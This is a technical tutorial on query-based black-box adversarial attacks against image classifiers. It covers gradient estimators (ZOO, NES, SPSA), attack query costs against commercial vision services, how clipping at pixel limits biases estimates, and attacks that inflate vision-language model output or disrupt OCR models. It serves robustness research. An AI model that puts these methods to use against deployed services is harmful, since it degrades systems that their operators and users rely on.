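# Black-box adversarial attacks with estimated gradients under pixel-value limits

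## What does the attacker see, and which images may it send?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier searches for a small change to an image that makes the classifier return a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot inspect the classifier and can only send it images and read its outputs, like anyone who uses a commercial image-recognition service over the internet. Many black-box attacks estimate a gradient. The attacker sends several slightly different images, compares the outputs, and infers which pixel changes push the classifier towards error. Pixel values must stay within a fixed range, so the attacker cannot send every image the method calls for.

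Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used such an attack to make Google's commercial Cloud Vision service return labels they chose. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as the Best Defense*, used one to protect portraits from software that manipulates them. Their method alters a photograph before its owner publishes it, so that the software returns the picture almost unchanged.

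### The image, the classifier and the error

A classifier takes an image as a list of d numbers, x = (x_1, …, x_d). A greyscale image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 numbers. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 points with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. Inception-v3, a network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, takes 268,203 numbers. Here, "pixel" means one of these numbers, so a point in a colour image counts as three pixels. Image files commonly store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts every value in [0,1].

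The classifier takes x and computes a raw score Z_k(x), called a logit, for each of K classes. It then turns the logits into probabilities by the softmax rule,

F_k(x) = exp(Z_k(x)) / (exp(Z_1(x)) + … + exp(Z_K(x))),

which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. The label is the class with the largest probability. Let y be the label of the original image. In an untargeted attack, any other label counts as success. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a class t beforehand and succeeds only if the classifier returns t. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of the field, illustrate the difference with face recognition: somebody who wants to dodge a camera is content with any wrong name, while an impersonator needs the name of one particular authorised user. Targeted attacks are the harder kind, since every targeted success would also count as an untargeted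 one but not the other way round.

### Access, and why queries are the cost that counts

An attacker with full (white-box) access knows the network's structure and weights and can compute the exact gradient by backpropagation, the same procedure that trains the network. A black-box attacker has only the results of queries, each consisting of one image sent and the output the service returns. That output is a set of class probabilities or comparable numbers under score-based access, and only the winning class under label-only access. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) still makes this distinction, though it uses the common synonym "decision-based" for label-only and adds a limit Q on the number of queries.

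Some real services reveal less than a full set of class probabilities. When Ilyas and colleagues wrote, Google Cloud Vision returned confidence scores for only the top few classes, and these scores did not sum to 1. Google Photos returned labels without scores.

An attacker with full access to a model can compute as many gradients as time allows. A black-box attacker must query the model for each observation, and queries can cost money. In 2018 the image-screening service Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries cost about $2,400. Providers also limit how fast a customer may send images, and a long run of nearly identical images may expose the attacker.

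Ilyas and colleagues showed how much the type of access matters with targeted attacks on Inception-v3 that could change each pixel by at most 0.05. When the attacker saw the class probabilities, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images and needed a median of 11,550 queries. When the attacker saw only the top class and its probability, the success rate fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624. With the top label alone, the attack succeeded on 90% of a smaller sample of 100 images and needed a median of 2.7 million queries. At Clarifai's price, the median attack would cost about $28 with the class probabilities and about $6,500 with the top label alone. These figures cover one family of methods in 2018 and only targeted attacks, which are the harder kind, but they explain why papers in this field compare methods by queries rather than by computing time.

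### The attack objective

To use the scores, the attacker condenses them into one number, the attack objective f, and tries to raise it. A good choice for the untargeted case is

f(x) = max over i ≠ y of log F_i(x) − log F_y(x),

the log-probability of the strongest rival class minus that of the original class. It is negative as long as the classifier still prefers y and turns positive when a rival overtakes. For a targeted attack the corresponding form is

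f(x) = log F_t(x) − max over i ≠ t of log F_i(x).

Both objectives come from *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), an early score-based attack, but with the sign reversed, because *ZOO* writes them as losses to be minimised. *ZOO* also holds the loss constant once the desired class leads by a margin κ, because the attack minimises the size of the perturbation at the same time and a larger lead would bring no benefit.

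Logarithms make the attacker's progress easier to see when the network gives nearly all the probability to one class, as well-trained networks often do. Suppose the original class has probability 0.9999 and its strongest rival 0.00005, and a small change to the image doubles the rival's probability to 0.0001 while the original's drops to 0.99985. The gap between the probabilities narrows by only 0.0001, which rounding errors can easily hide. In natural logarithms, the same change raises f from −9.90 to −9.21, an increase of 0.69.

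The softmax rule shows that this is no accident of the numbers. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels in the difference of the logarithms:

log F_i(x) − log F_y(x) = Z_i(x) − Z_y(x).

The attacker can thus recover the difference between two logits, which are values inside the network that the service never reveals, if the service reports small probabilities to enough digits. This difference keeps its slope as one class approaches certainty, whereas plain probabilities flatten out. Taking the logarithm doesn't change what counts as success, because it preserves the order of the classes. Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential to their attack, but not every attack uses it. Javeri and colleagues use the difference between the two largest plain probabilities, and Ilyas and colleagues estimate the gradient of the target class's probability itself.

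The method does not require a classifier. Yeh and colleagues attacked portrait software that returns an image T(x′) for each altered image x′. They wanted this output to resemble the original photograph x. The attacker again gets one number per query and tries to raise it. Here that number is f(x′) = −‖T(x′) − x‖², the negative of the summed squared differences between the output and the original.

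### The feasible set

The altered image x′ must meet two requirements. First, every pixel must lie within the pixel limits, [0,1]. According to *Noisier2Noise* (2019), a paper on removing noise from photographs, pixel values are bounded because incoming light cannot be negative, camera sensors saturate, and common file formats have a fixed number of levels. Carlini and Wagner note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the optimisation literature calls this kind of requirement a "box constraint", and work on adversarial examples uses the same term.

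The second requirement is the perturbation budget ε, the largest distance from the original that the attacker allows, so that a person looking at x′ notices nothing amiss. The simplest budget applies to each pixel separately: no pixel may move by more than ε. (Mathematicians call this the ℓ∞ norm; other norms limit, for instance, the Euclidean length of the whole change.) An image that meets both requirements belongs to the feasible set. For a per-pixel budget, as Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, write it out, pixel i of the altered image must satisfy

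max(0, x_i − ε) ≤ x′_i ≤ min(1, x_i + ε).

Each pixel has its own interval of allowed values, which does not depend on the values of the other pixels. The feasible set is therefore a d-dimensional box with sides of unequal length.

A bright pixel with x_i = 0.98 could rise to 1.011 under the common budget ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), but the pixel limit stops it at 1. It can fall by the full budget, to 0.949. The pixel's room, the distance it can still move before it leaves the feasible set, is therefore 0.02 upward and about 0.031 downward, or roughly five levels up and eight down on the 0 to 255 scale.

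Room is measured from a pixel's current value, so it changes during the attack. If the attacker raises this pixel to 1, its upward room falls to 0 and its downward room grows to 0.051. A pixel at either end of its interval is saturated, meaning it can move in only one direction. In the original image, the saturated pixels are those with value 0 or 1. During an attack, pixels that have changed by the full amount allowed in either direction also become saturated.

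If a proposed image falls outside the box, the attacker usually clips it, setting each out-of-range pixel to its nearest limit and leaving the rest unchanged. For example, if the attacker tries to move the pixel above from 0.98 to 1.005, clipping returns 1. Projection, which is more general, replaces a proposed image z with the point of the feasible set nearest to z in Euclidean distance. With a per-pixel budget, clipping and projection give the same result. The squared distance from z to a candidate x′ is the sum of (x′_i − z_i)² over all pixels, and because the intervals are independent, the attacker can minimize each term separately by moving each out-of-range pixel to the nearer end of its interval. Yeh and colleagues chose the per-pixel budget for this convenience. With a Euclidean budget, the feasible set is the intersection of a ball and a cube, and clipping to [0,1] does not generally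 find the nearest point.

A program may clip each pixel twice, once to the budget interval and once to [0,1]. The original pixel value lies in both intervals, so they always overlap, and clipping in either order gives the same result as clipping once to their intersection.

### How many pixels start at a limit?

The share of saturated pixels, those already at 0 or 1, depends heavily on the pictures. MNIST digits are light strokes on a black background, and *Sparse arrays of signatures for online character recognition* (2013) reports that an average of 150 of their 784 pixels are non-zero, which leaves 81% at exactly 0. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) gives almost the same figure, 81.3%, after reducing every pixel to 0 or 1. (The printed formula is for the share of non-zero pixels, but the accompanying text makes clear that the number refers to the background.)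 Neither figure includes the pixels at 1 in the brightest parts of the strokes, so the full share of saturated pixels must be higher.

A calculation that Ding and colleagues made for another purpose puts a ceiling on the number of saturated pixels. They computed the volume of the feasible set, which is the product of the lengths of all d intervals, and expressed it in bits, as a logarithm to base 2. A pixel at least ε away from both 0 and 1 has an interval of length 2ε. A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 has an interval half as long, which reduces the volume by exactly one bit. Pixels in between lose a fraction of a bit, about 0.29 for the one at 0.98. The number of saturated pixels therefore can't exceed the total loss in bits.

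For MNIST test images at ε = 0.3, the average loss is about 720 bits out of a possible 784, so at most 92% of the pixels are saturated on average. The count of zeros gives a lower bound of 81%. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the loss is 84 bits out of 3,072, so the average share is at most 2.7%. Neither upper bound appears in the paper, but both follow from its volumes. The true share for CIFAR-10 is probably below 2.7%, because pixels a few levels away from 0 or 255 account for some of the 84 bits.

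There seems to be no published direct count of saturated pixels in CIFAR-10. *PixelCNN++* (2017), which describes a model for generating images, reports that the value 255 is much more frequent there than its neighbours, so the true share is not negligible. For ImageNet, there appears to be no published figure, and the nearest evidence is qualitative. *Image declipping with deep networks* (2018), on the repair of over- and underexposed photographs, found some clipped pixels in almost every image tested. A dataset's average may also mislead for a single photograph, since a picture with a blown-out sky can have far more saturated pixels than the average.

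The attack sends probes, which are images used only to measure how f changes around the current image, and then takes a step to a new image. Both the probes and the new image must keep all their pixel values in [0,1]. Strictly speaking, the perturbation budget applies only to the new image, because probes don't have to resemble the original.

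## How is a gradient estimated from scores, and how accurate is the estimate?

The gradient of f at an image x is a list of d slopes, g = (g_1, …, g_d). Each g_i is the rate at which f rises when pixel i rises and all other pixels stay the same. Among all very small steps of equal Euclidean length, a step along g raises f the most. A black-box attacker has to estimate g with probes. For simplicity, we assume for now that no probe pushes a pixel past its limits. Clipping such a probe would change the direction in which it measures f.

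### One pixel at a time

Let e_i be the list with 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. The attacker sends the two probes x + he_i and x − he_i and computes

ĝ_i = [f(x + he_i) − f(x − he_i)] / (2h).

A Taylor expansion gives the error. With f″ and f‴ for the second and third derivatives along pixel i,

f(x ± he_i) = f(x) ± h g_i + (h²/2) f″ ± (h³/6) f‴ + …

The terms f(x) and (h²/2) f″ are the same on both sides, so the subtraction removes them and leaves

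ĝ_i = g_i + (h²/6) f‴ + …

The two-sided difference has an error of order h², so halving the probe radius h cuts the error to a quarter. A one-sided difference, [f(x + he_i) − f(x)]/h, keeps the second-derivative term, so its error is of order h. However, it needs only d + 1 queries for the whole gradient instead of 2d, because all pixels share the query f(x).

The expansion assumes that f is smooth, but many networks have logits that are piecewise linear in the pixels, so the logit difference used as f is piecewise linear too. Within one linear piece, the two-sided difference is exact. If there is a kink between the two probes, the formula returns the average slope between them.

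The drawback of this method is that a full gradient takes 2d queries, which is 1,568 for an MNIST digit, 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 536,406 for the 299 × 299 × 3 input of Inception-v3. At Clarifai's 2018 price, one gradient for Inception-v3 would have cost nearly $1,300, and an attack needs a new gradient after every step.

### All pixels at once

The attacker can instead change every pixel in the same probe. Let u be a direction drawn at random from the unit sphere, so that its squared entries add up to 1 and no direction is more likely than another. The attacker sends x + hu and x − hu and computes

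s = [f(x + hu) − f(x − hu)] / (2h).

By the same expansion, s equals the slope of f along u, which is g·u = g_1u_1 + … + g_du_d, with an error of order h². A single slope does not reveal which pixels caused the change. The attacker multiplies it by u anyway, repeats the measurement for q directions and takes the average:

ĝ = (s_1u_1 + … + s_qu_q) / q.

This method is called random gradient-free (RGF) estimation. The term su points in a direction in which f rises. If f rises along u, s is positive and su points along u, but if f falls along u, s is negative and su points the opposite way.

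The expectation of ĝ points in the direction of the gradient. Entry i of su is the sum of g_j u_j u_i over all pixels j. When j differs from i, u_j u_i averages to zero, because the same direction with the sign of u_i reversed is equally likely. The squares u_i² have the same average for every pixel and add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. Entry i therefore averages g_i/d, and the expectation of ĝ is g/d. The attacker can correct for the factor of 1/d by multiplying ĝ by d or by choosing the step length separately.

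### RGF, NES and SPSA

Researchers from several traditions arrived at nearly the same formula. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025) give one expression that covers directions from the sphere, single pixels chosen at random and Gaussian directions, and they credit the Gaussian version to Nesterov and Spokoiny. In the Gaussian version, each entry of u is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the probes are x ± σu. The length of u is then close to √d, so the probe radius h is about σ√d. The squares u_i² average 1 instead of 1/d, so with σ in place of h in the formula, the estimate averages to g.

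Natural evolution strategies (NES) begin with a different aim. They maximise the average of f over a cloud of noisy copies of x, where σ sets the amount of noise per pixel. The gradient of this average has a convenient form:

∇ E[f(x + σu)] = E[f(x + σu) u] / σ.

Moving the centre of the cloud changes only how probable each noisy copy is. For normal noise, the relative change in that probability is u/σ, so the right-hand side depends only on values of f.

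Sampling this expression directly gives a very noisy estimate. Every sample contains the term f(x)u/σ, which averages out slowly. If f(x) is −9.9 and σ is 0.001, this term adds a random number with a typical size of about 9,900 to each pixel's entry. Ilyas and colleagues remove the term by pairing each direction with its opposite. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an early version of their paper, shows that the paired estimate is an average of two-sided differences along Gaussian directions, so NES in this form is the same as Gaussian RGF. Subtracting f(x) from every score also removes the term, and Qiu and colleagues prove that this subtraction is equivalent to a standard noise-reduction technique in REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm.

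The NES derivation also shows that, for any σ, the estimate averages to the exact gradient of the blurred objective E[f(x + σu)]. The method therefore still works when f has kinks or jumps.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall introduced in 1992, sets each entry of u to +1 or −1 with equal probability. For pixel i, Spall's formula divides the measured difference by 2σu_i, which is the same as multiplying it by u_i/(2σ) because 1/u_i = u_i when u_i is ±1. Classical SPSA takes a step after every pair of probes and gradually shrinks both σ and the step, whereas NES averages many pairs before each step. SPSA also moves every pixel by exactly σ, while a Gaussian direction with 268,203 entries will usually move a few pixels by more than 4σ. This makes little difference while every pixel has room to move, but a large move reaches a pixel limit sooner.

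### How close is the estimate to the gradient?

The cosine of the angle θ between ĝ and g measures how good a single estimate is, which the average over many estimates does not show. It is 1 when ĝ points in the same direction as g, and 0 when ĝ is at right angles to g and therefore useless. A small step along ĝ raises f by cos θ times as much as a step of the same length along g.

Suppose first that the q unit directions are perpendicular to one another. The slopes s_1, …, s_q are then the coordinates of g along these directions, and the estimate points along the projection of g onto the space they span. The squared cosine is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in this space:

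cos² θ = (s_1² + … + s_q²) / ‖g‖².

Together, d perpendicular directions capture the whole gradient, so their shares add up to 1. Since the directions are random, each share has the same average, 1/d. With q directions, the squared cosine therefore averages q/d.

Independent random directions are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. For Inception-v3, the cosine between two of them is typically about 1/√d, or 0.002. Accounting for this overlap changes the squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients from q/d to roughly q/(q + d), which is almost the same when q is much smaller than d. With q = d independent directions, the squared cosine is about one half, whereas measuring all d pixels separately recovers the whole gradient with the same 2d queries.

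| Input | Pixels d | Queries for a full gradient | Cosine with q = 50 | Directions needed for a cosine of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1,568 | 0.25 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 6,144 | 0.13 | 31 |
| Inception-v3 | 268,203 | 536,406 | 0.014 | 2,682 |

For Inception-v3, estimating the gradient from 50 directions requires 100 queries, and the estimate is 89.2 degrees away from the true gradient. The cosine of this angle grows with the square root of the number of directions, so doubling it requires four times as many queries.

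Ilyas and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss theorem, a result about random projections, to argue that the estimate has nearly the same length as the true gradient and that the number of directions needed does not depend on d. But the theorem applies to the list of q measured slopes, suitably scaled, and not to the image-sized estimate assembled from them. In the Gaussian version, the assembled estimate is longer than the gradient by a factor of about √(d/q), which is 73 in the example above. Its component along g has about the right length, and nearly all the rest is random movement at right angles to g. Even a correct bound on the estimate's length would not limit the error in its direction.

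### Why a poor estimate is enough

An estimate with a cosine of 0.014 still points uphill. If f is close to linear over the probe radius, the dot product ĝ·g is the average of the squared slopes s_k², which cannot be negative. A sufficiently short step along ĝ will then raise f, because the gain shrinks in proportion to the step's length while the loss from curvature shrinks with its square. Because the estimate is inaccurate, the attacker has to take shorter steps.

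Each estimate is inaccurate, but it takes so few queries that an attack gains more from many estimates than from one exact gradient. For Inception-v3, an exact gradient takes as many queries as 5,364 estimates with 50 directions each. If the slope stayed the same, 5,364 steps with a cosine of 0.014 would together raise f about 73 times as much as one exact step, with every step the same length.

The errors also cancel over time, because each step uses new directions and its sideways part is therefore unrelated to those of earlier steps. Over T steps of equal length, the total useful movement grows in proportion to T, but the total sideways movement grows only in proportion to √T, as in a random walk. The squared cosine of the total movement is then about Tq/(Tq + d), the same as if the attacker had measured all Tq directions before taking a single step. Spreading the queries over many steps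 is therefore just as accurate, and it lets the attacker follow the gradient as it changes.

The median attack by Ilyas and colleagues used 11,550 queries, or 5,775 pairs of probes. By this formula, the cosine between its total movement and the gradient would have been only about 0.15 if the gradient had stayed constant, yet nearly all the attacks succeeded.

The large perturbation budget explains much of this. A change of 0.05 in each of 268,203 pixel values has a Euclidean length of about 26. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an attack with full access to the same network fooled it with changes of average length 0.37. A direction with a cosine of 0.15 needs a change roughly seven times as long, or 2.5, which is about a tenth of the length allowed. The comparison is rough, because 0.37 is for untargeted attacks and f is not linear over such distances, but the budget clearly allows a lot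 of wasted movement.

### From ZOO to NES

ZOO, the 2017 attack by Chen and colleagues, picked 128 pixel coordinates in each iteration. It estimated their slopes one at a time, using 256 queries in total, and then updated those coordinates without estimating the rest of the gradient. Adam, a standard optimiser, set the size of each update using running averages of that coordinate's earlier slopes. One extra query at the current image also gives the second derivatives, which Chen and colleagues used in a version of Newton's method. This version was generally slower than Adam and produced larger distortions.

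On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO performed almost as well as the full-access attack it was modelled on. All its untargeted attacks succeeded. The average Euclidean distortion was 1.50 on MNIST, compared with 1.48 for the full-access attack, and 0.20 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.18.

Inception-v3 takes much larger images, so Chen and colleagues reduced the search space. ZOO adjusted a coarse 32 × 32 × 3 noise image and enlarged it to 299 × 299 × 3 by interpolation before adding it to the photograph. This cut the number of values to optimise from 268,203 to 3,072. In 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, ZOO could estimate the gradient for each value about 62 times. Its untargeted attacks fooled the network on 88.9% of 150 images, with an average distortion of 1.20. The full-access attack succeeded on every image with an average distortion of 0.37, about a third as large. Chen and colleagues expected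 more iterations to improve ZOO's success rate and distortion.

NES sharply reduced the number of queries. The 2017 paper by Ilyas and colleagues reports targeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset, with a per-pixel budget of 0.05. On CIFAR-10, 99.6% succeeded with a mean of 4,910 queries, fewer than a single full gradient would require. On ImageNet, 99.2% succeeded with a mean of 24,780, less than 5% of the queries needed for a full gradient. The ImageNet mean is more than twice the final paper's median, which would be expected if a minority of images needed very long attacks.

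Ilyas and colleagues report needing two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than ZOO. Part of that gap arises because ZOO also uses queries to make the perturbation as small as possible. The accuracy formula does not explain the gap, because single pixels chosen at random are perpendicular directions, and q of them therefore also give an average squared cosine of q/d.

The perturbation budget is a better explanation. Suppose the attacker measures 5,775 directions under a per-pixel budget. If each direction is a single pixel, the attacker can change at most 2.2% of the image, and so gets about 2.2% of the increase in f that the budget would allow with an exact gradient. Random directions involve every pixel, so the attacker can move each pixel by the full budget according to the sign of its estimated slope. This achieves about 15% of that increase if the entries of g are spread roughly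 like a normal distribution. The advantage of random directions disappears with a Euclidean budget, because a change confined to a few pixels can then use the whole permitted length. ZOO's coarse noise image also reduces the advantage, since each of its numbers affects a whole patch of the photograph.

### Ways to cut the number of queries

ZOO's coarse noise image is an example of a general method, which is to search a smaller space than the full image. Suppose this space has m dimensions and contains a share ρ of the gradient's squared length. With q directions inside it, the average squared cosine is ρq/m instead of q/d, so the smaller space helps if ρ is greater than m/d. For a 32 × 32 × 3 noise image and Inception-v3, m/d is 1.1%, so the attacker gains if smooth patterns contain more than that share of the gradient's squared length. The drawback is that the cosine can't exceed √ρ, however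 many queries the attacker makes, and some images may have no adversarial example within the smaller space.

Chen and colleagues tested a photograph of a bagel that had resisted even an untargeted attack in the 32 × 32 × 3 space. They tried the harder task of making Inception-v3 label it a grand piano, a class the network had given a probability of 0.0006%. They began with the coarse noise image, enlarged it to 64 × 64 × 3 after 2,000 iterations and to 128 × 128 × 3 after 10,000, and concentrated the measurements on regions where earlier updates had changed the pixels most. The attack succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual enlargement, it did not succeed within the limit of 20,000 iterations. Without the concentration on those regions, it took until iteration 17,403. For this one image, the small space sped up the early search but had to be enlarged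 later.

An attacker can also use prior knowledge of where the gradient is likely to point. Such a prior may come from a substitute network, for which the attacker can compute exact gradients, or from the previous step of the attack. Let v be the suggested unit direction and α its cosine with the true gradient. If the attacker measures f along v and along q − 1 random directions perpendicular to it, the average squared cosine becomes

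α² + (1 − α²)(q − 1)/(d − 1).

Even a weak prior can make the estimate much more accurate. With α = 0.1 and q = 50, the cosine for Inception-v3 rises from 0.014 to 0.10. Reaching 0.10 without the prior would take 2,682 random directions. If the prior is useless (α = 0), the attacker wastes only one of the 50 directions. Qiu and colleagues cite 2021 work by Cheng and colleagues that similarly uses earlier gradient estimates to improve the current one.

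Qiu and colleagues' own method, ZoAR, also uses information from earlier queries. It stores the scores and directions from the last N iterations, with K queries in each. It subtracts the average stored score from every stored score, multiplies each difference by its direction and averages the results. With K = 2 and N = 6, an attacker bases each estimate on 12 directions but makes only two new queries. The older scores come from slightly different images, so the expected value of the estimate is the mean of the gradients at the last N images instead of the current gradient. In Qiu and colleagues' error bound, the random error falls as N grows, while the error from outdated scores increases with N and with the square of the step size.

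They tested ZoAR with these settings on a two-layer network trained on MNIST and counted the iterations until the first successful attack, averaged over five runs. With ZO-AdaMM, an Adam-like update rule, the count fell from 6,530 for standard estimation to 1,100 for ZoAR, a speed-up of 5.92 times. With R-AdaZO, an update rule that already smooths out some of the noise, it fell from 2,330 to 856, a speed-up of 2.72 times. Standard estimation as they define it also needs a query at the current image in every iteration, and ZoAR does not, so the reduction in queries should be somewhat larger than the reduction in iterations.

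Reuse accounts for only part of this gain. When Qiu and colleagues kept the averaged score but reused no old queries, the speed-up was still 2.0 times with ZO-AdaMM and 1.87 times with R-AdaZO. This is plausible because old queries add no new directions, and the random errors of successive steps tend to cancel even without reuse. ReLIZO, another method that reuses queries, found no successful attack within the query limit. Results from a small network with 784 inputs are also weak evidence of how much reuse would help on an image with hundreds of thousands of pixels.

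### The same estimator on vision-language models

Attackers can also use these estimators on systems that do more than classify. In *VLMInferSlow*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) attacked vision-language models, which take an image and write text about it, to make them waste computing time by writing too much. The attack objective rewards a long output, a low probability of the marker that ends the text, and an even spread of probability over the candidates for each next word. They estimated the objective's gradient with NES, using five pairs of probes per step for 500 steps, or 5,000 queries per image.

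For an input of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixels, five directions give a cosine of about 0.006 between the estimated and true gradients. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss bound, which Wang and colleagues present as a theoretical guarantee for their estimate, does not guarantee anything about its direction. Accumulation over 500 steps better explains their results, since 2,500 directions would bring the cosine to about 0.13 if the gradient stayed constant.

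The attack lengthened the model Flamingo's captions for photographs from the MS-COCO collection by an average of 128%. The increase was 72% for BLIP, 76% for GIT and 52% for Florence. Later tests on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and MiniGPT-4 gave increases between 47% and 79%. Random noise alone shortened Flamingo's captions by 4%, so the estimated gradient mattered on Flamingo. Verbose Images, an earlier attack with full access to the model, achieved increases of 122% on Flamingo and 125% on BLIP, but it ran for only 50 steps and changed the images less on Flamingo.

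Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker receives word probabilities along with the text, and they describe this as normal for commercial services. Their experiments used openly available models, so they did not test that claim. Without the probabilities, the attack can still target output length, which can be measured from the text alone. When length was the only objective, Flamingo's captions grew by 64%.

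Length is a whole number, so a tiny change to one pixel usually leaves it the same, and a pixel-by-pixel difference would be zero almost everywhere. The average length over many noisy copies of an image does change smoothly, and NES tries to increase this average. Wang and colleagues used a lot of noise (σ = 0.1), which moves a typical pixel by a tenth of its full range. The noisy copies are about 39 units from the current image in Euclidean distance, nearly four times the distance between the finished adversarial images for Flamingo and their originals. Many pixels in the bright and dark parts of a photograph are less than a tenth of the range from the maximum or minimum value.

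## What happens to the estimate when probes cross the pixel limits?

The gradient estimate formulas use the attacker's planned displacement, hu for one probe and −hu for the other. An image file cannot store a pixel value above 1 or below 0, so the attacker has to clip any probe that crosses a limit before sending it. The model then scores a different image from the one in the formula.

### A clipped pair of probes

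If pixel i is already at 1 and u_i > 0, the probe x + hu would set it to 1 + hu_i, which clipping reduces to 1. The probe x − hu sets it to 1 − hu_i, which is within the limits. The two probes therefore differ by hu_i at this pixel, but the formula divides by 2h, as if they differed by 2hu_i. If u_i is negative, x − hu is clipped instead, and the difference is again half of what the attacker intended. The same happens at a pixel that is already at 0.

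Suppose h = 0.002, f has a slope of 3 along this pixel, and the attacker changes no other pixel. The probes set the pixel to 1 and 0.998, so their scores differ by 0.006. Dividing by 2h = 0.004 gives 1.5, half the true slope.

With a random direction, the measured slope s mixes all the pixels. If f is close to linear over the probe radius, each saturated pixel contributes half its share:

s = (sum of g_j u_j over pixels with enough room) + ½ (sum of g_j u_j over saturated pixels).

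Multiplying by u_i and averaging over directions, as before, gives g_i/d for a pixel with enough room and g_i/(2d) for a saturated one. On average, RGF with clipped probes halves the gradient estimate at every saturated pixel and leaves the rest correct.

Clipping also makes the two-sided difference less accurate, because the probes no longer lie at equal distances on either side of x. The second-derivative terms therefore do not cancel, and the error from curvature along a saturated pixel is of order h instead of h².

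A pixel close to a limit loses less than half. For Gaussian directions the exact factor is easy to find, because NES estimates the gradient of the average score over noisy copies of the image. If the attacker clips each copy, a tiny change in x_i alters the copy only when pixel i has not hit a limit. For linear f, the estimate therefore averages to

g_i × (probability that x_i + σu_i lies between 0 and 1).

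At a saturated pixel this probability is one half. With σ = 0.1, the noise level Wang and colleagues used to lengthen captions, it is 0.69 for a pixel at 0.95, 0.84 at 0.9 and 0.98 at 0.8. With σ = 0.001, it is above 0.999 even for a pixel one level below 255, so only pixels exactly at a limit are affected.

### How much does the halving matter?

Let φ be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in saturated pixels. The cosine between the true gradient and the half-corrected one that the estimate averages to is

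(1 − φ/2) / √(1 − 3φ/4).

This cosine is 1 when φ is 0 or 1, since halving every entry changes only the length. It is smallest at φ = 2/3, where it is 0.943, an angle of about 19 degrees. The cosine of a single estimate built from q directions falls by the same factor, so in the worst case the attacker needs an eighth more directions to reach the same accuracy. This loss is small compared with the random error, which reduces the cosine to 0.014 for Inception-v3 with 50 directions.

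If the gradient is spread evenly over the pixels, φ equals the share of saturated pixels. At the upper bound of 2.7% for CIFAR-10, the factor is 0.997. For MNIST, where at least 81% of the pixels are 0, the factor is about 0.95, and the average estimate is more than a third too short. An attacker who chooses the step length separately, or uses only the signs of the entries, does not need the estimate's length.

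### One-sided differences

A one-sided difference compares the clipped probe with the current image:

s = [f(clip(x + hu)) − f(x)] / h.

When a pixel has value 1, an outward draw (u_i > 0) does not move it and an inward draw moves it by the full step. Half the draws give information about this pixel, so the average estimate is again g_i/(2d).

Clipping also adds noise to the estimate. Without clipping, each pixel's displacement averages to zero. At a saturated pixel, a clipped displacement is either zero or inward, so it averages about 0.4h/√d inward. This average shift adds the same constant to every measured slope. The attacker multiplies the constant by directions that average to zero, so it doesn't change the average estimate. With a limited number of directions, however, it adds a random vector to the estimate, like the f(x)u/σ term that Ilyas and colleagues removed by pairing.

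The size of the constant depends on whether the slopes of f at the saturated pixels have the same sign. Suppose an MNIST digit has 635 pixels at 0, and the slope of f has the same magnitude at every pixel. If the signs are random, the constant is typically about a third of an ordinary measured slope and adds modest noise. If f rises whenever any of the 635 pixels brightens, their contributions add up, and the constant is about nine times an ordinary measured slope, large enough to dominate the measurement.

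Two-sided differences avoid this problem because both probes shift inward by the same amount on average, and the subtraction cancels that shift. An attacker who prefers one-sided differences can subtract the average score of the q probes instead of f(x), much as ZoAR does with its stored scores.

### Using the displacement actually sent

The attacker knows the value of every pixel before and after clipping, and can use this to correct the estimate. With one pixel at a time, the correction is obvious. Write x⁺ and x⁻ for the two clipped probes and divide by their real separation:

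ĝ_i = [f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)] / (x⁺_i − x⁻_i).

In the example above, this gives 0.006/0.002 = 3. At a saturated pixel, the formula becomes a one-sided difference with error of order h.

With random directions, replacing u in the estimate su with the displacement actually sent, v = (x⁺ − x⁻)/(2h), makes the bias worse. At a saturated pixel v_i = u_i/2, and the measured slope s already includes only half of that pixel's contribution, so multiplying by v_i halves it again. The average estimate for that pixel falls to g_i/(4d).

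The attacker should instead keep u and divide entry i of the finished estimate by the known factor, which is one half at a saturated pixel and, for Gaussian directions, the probability given above. With SPSA, a neater correction is to put the real separation x⁺_i − x⁻_i in the denominator of Spall's formula, which recovers g_i on average. With Gaussian directions this division would be unstable, because some displacements are close to zero. In the one-sided form, an outward move at a saturated pixel has length zero, so the division fails.

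None of these corrections adds information. The clipped probes move a saturated pixel half as far as planned, so its slope affects the scores half as much. Doubling the pixel's entry in the gradient estimate restores the average but also doubles the random error.

### An attack that projects its probes

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes images of pages. Their attacker sees only the output text. For untargeted attacks, the score is a similarity ratio between the model's outputs for the altered and original pages. The attack tries to lower this ratio over 20 steps, using four pairs of Gaussian probes per step.

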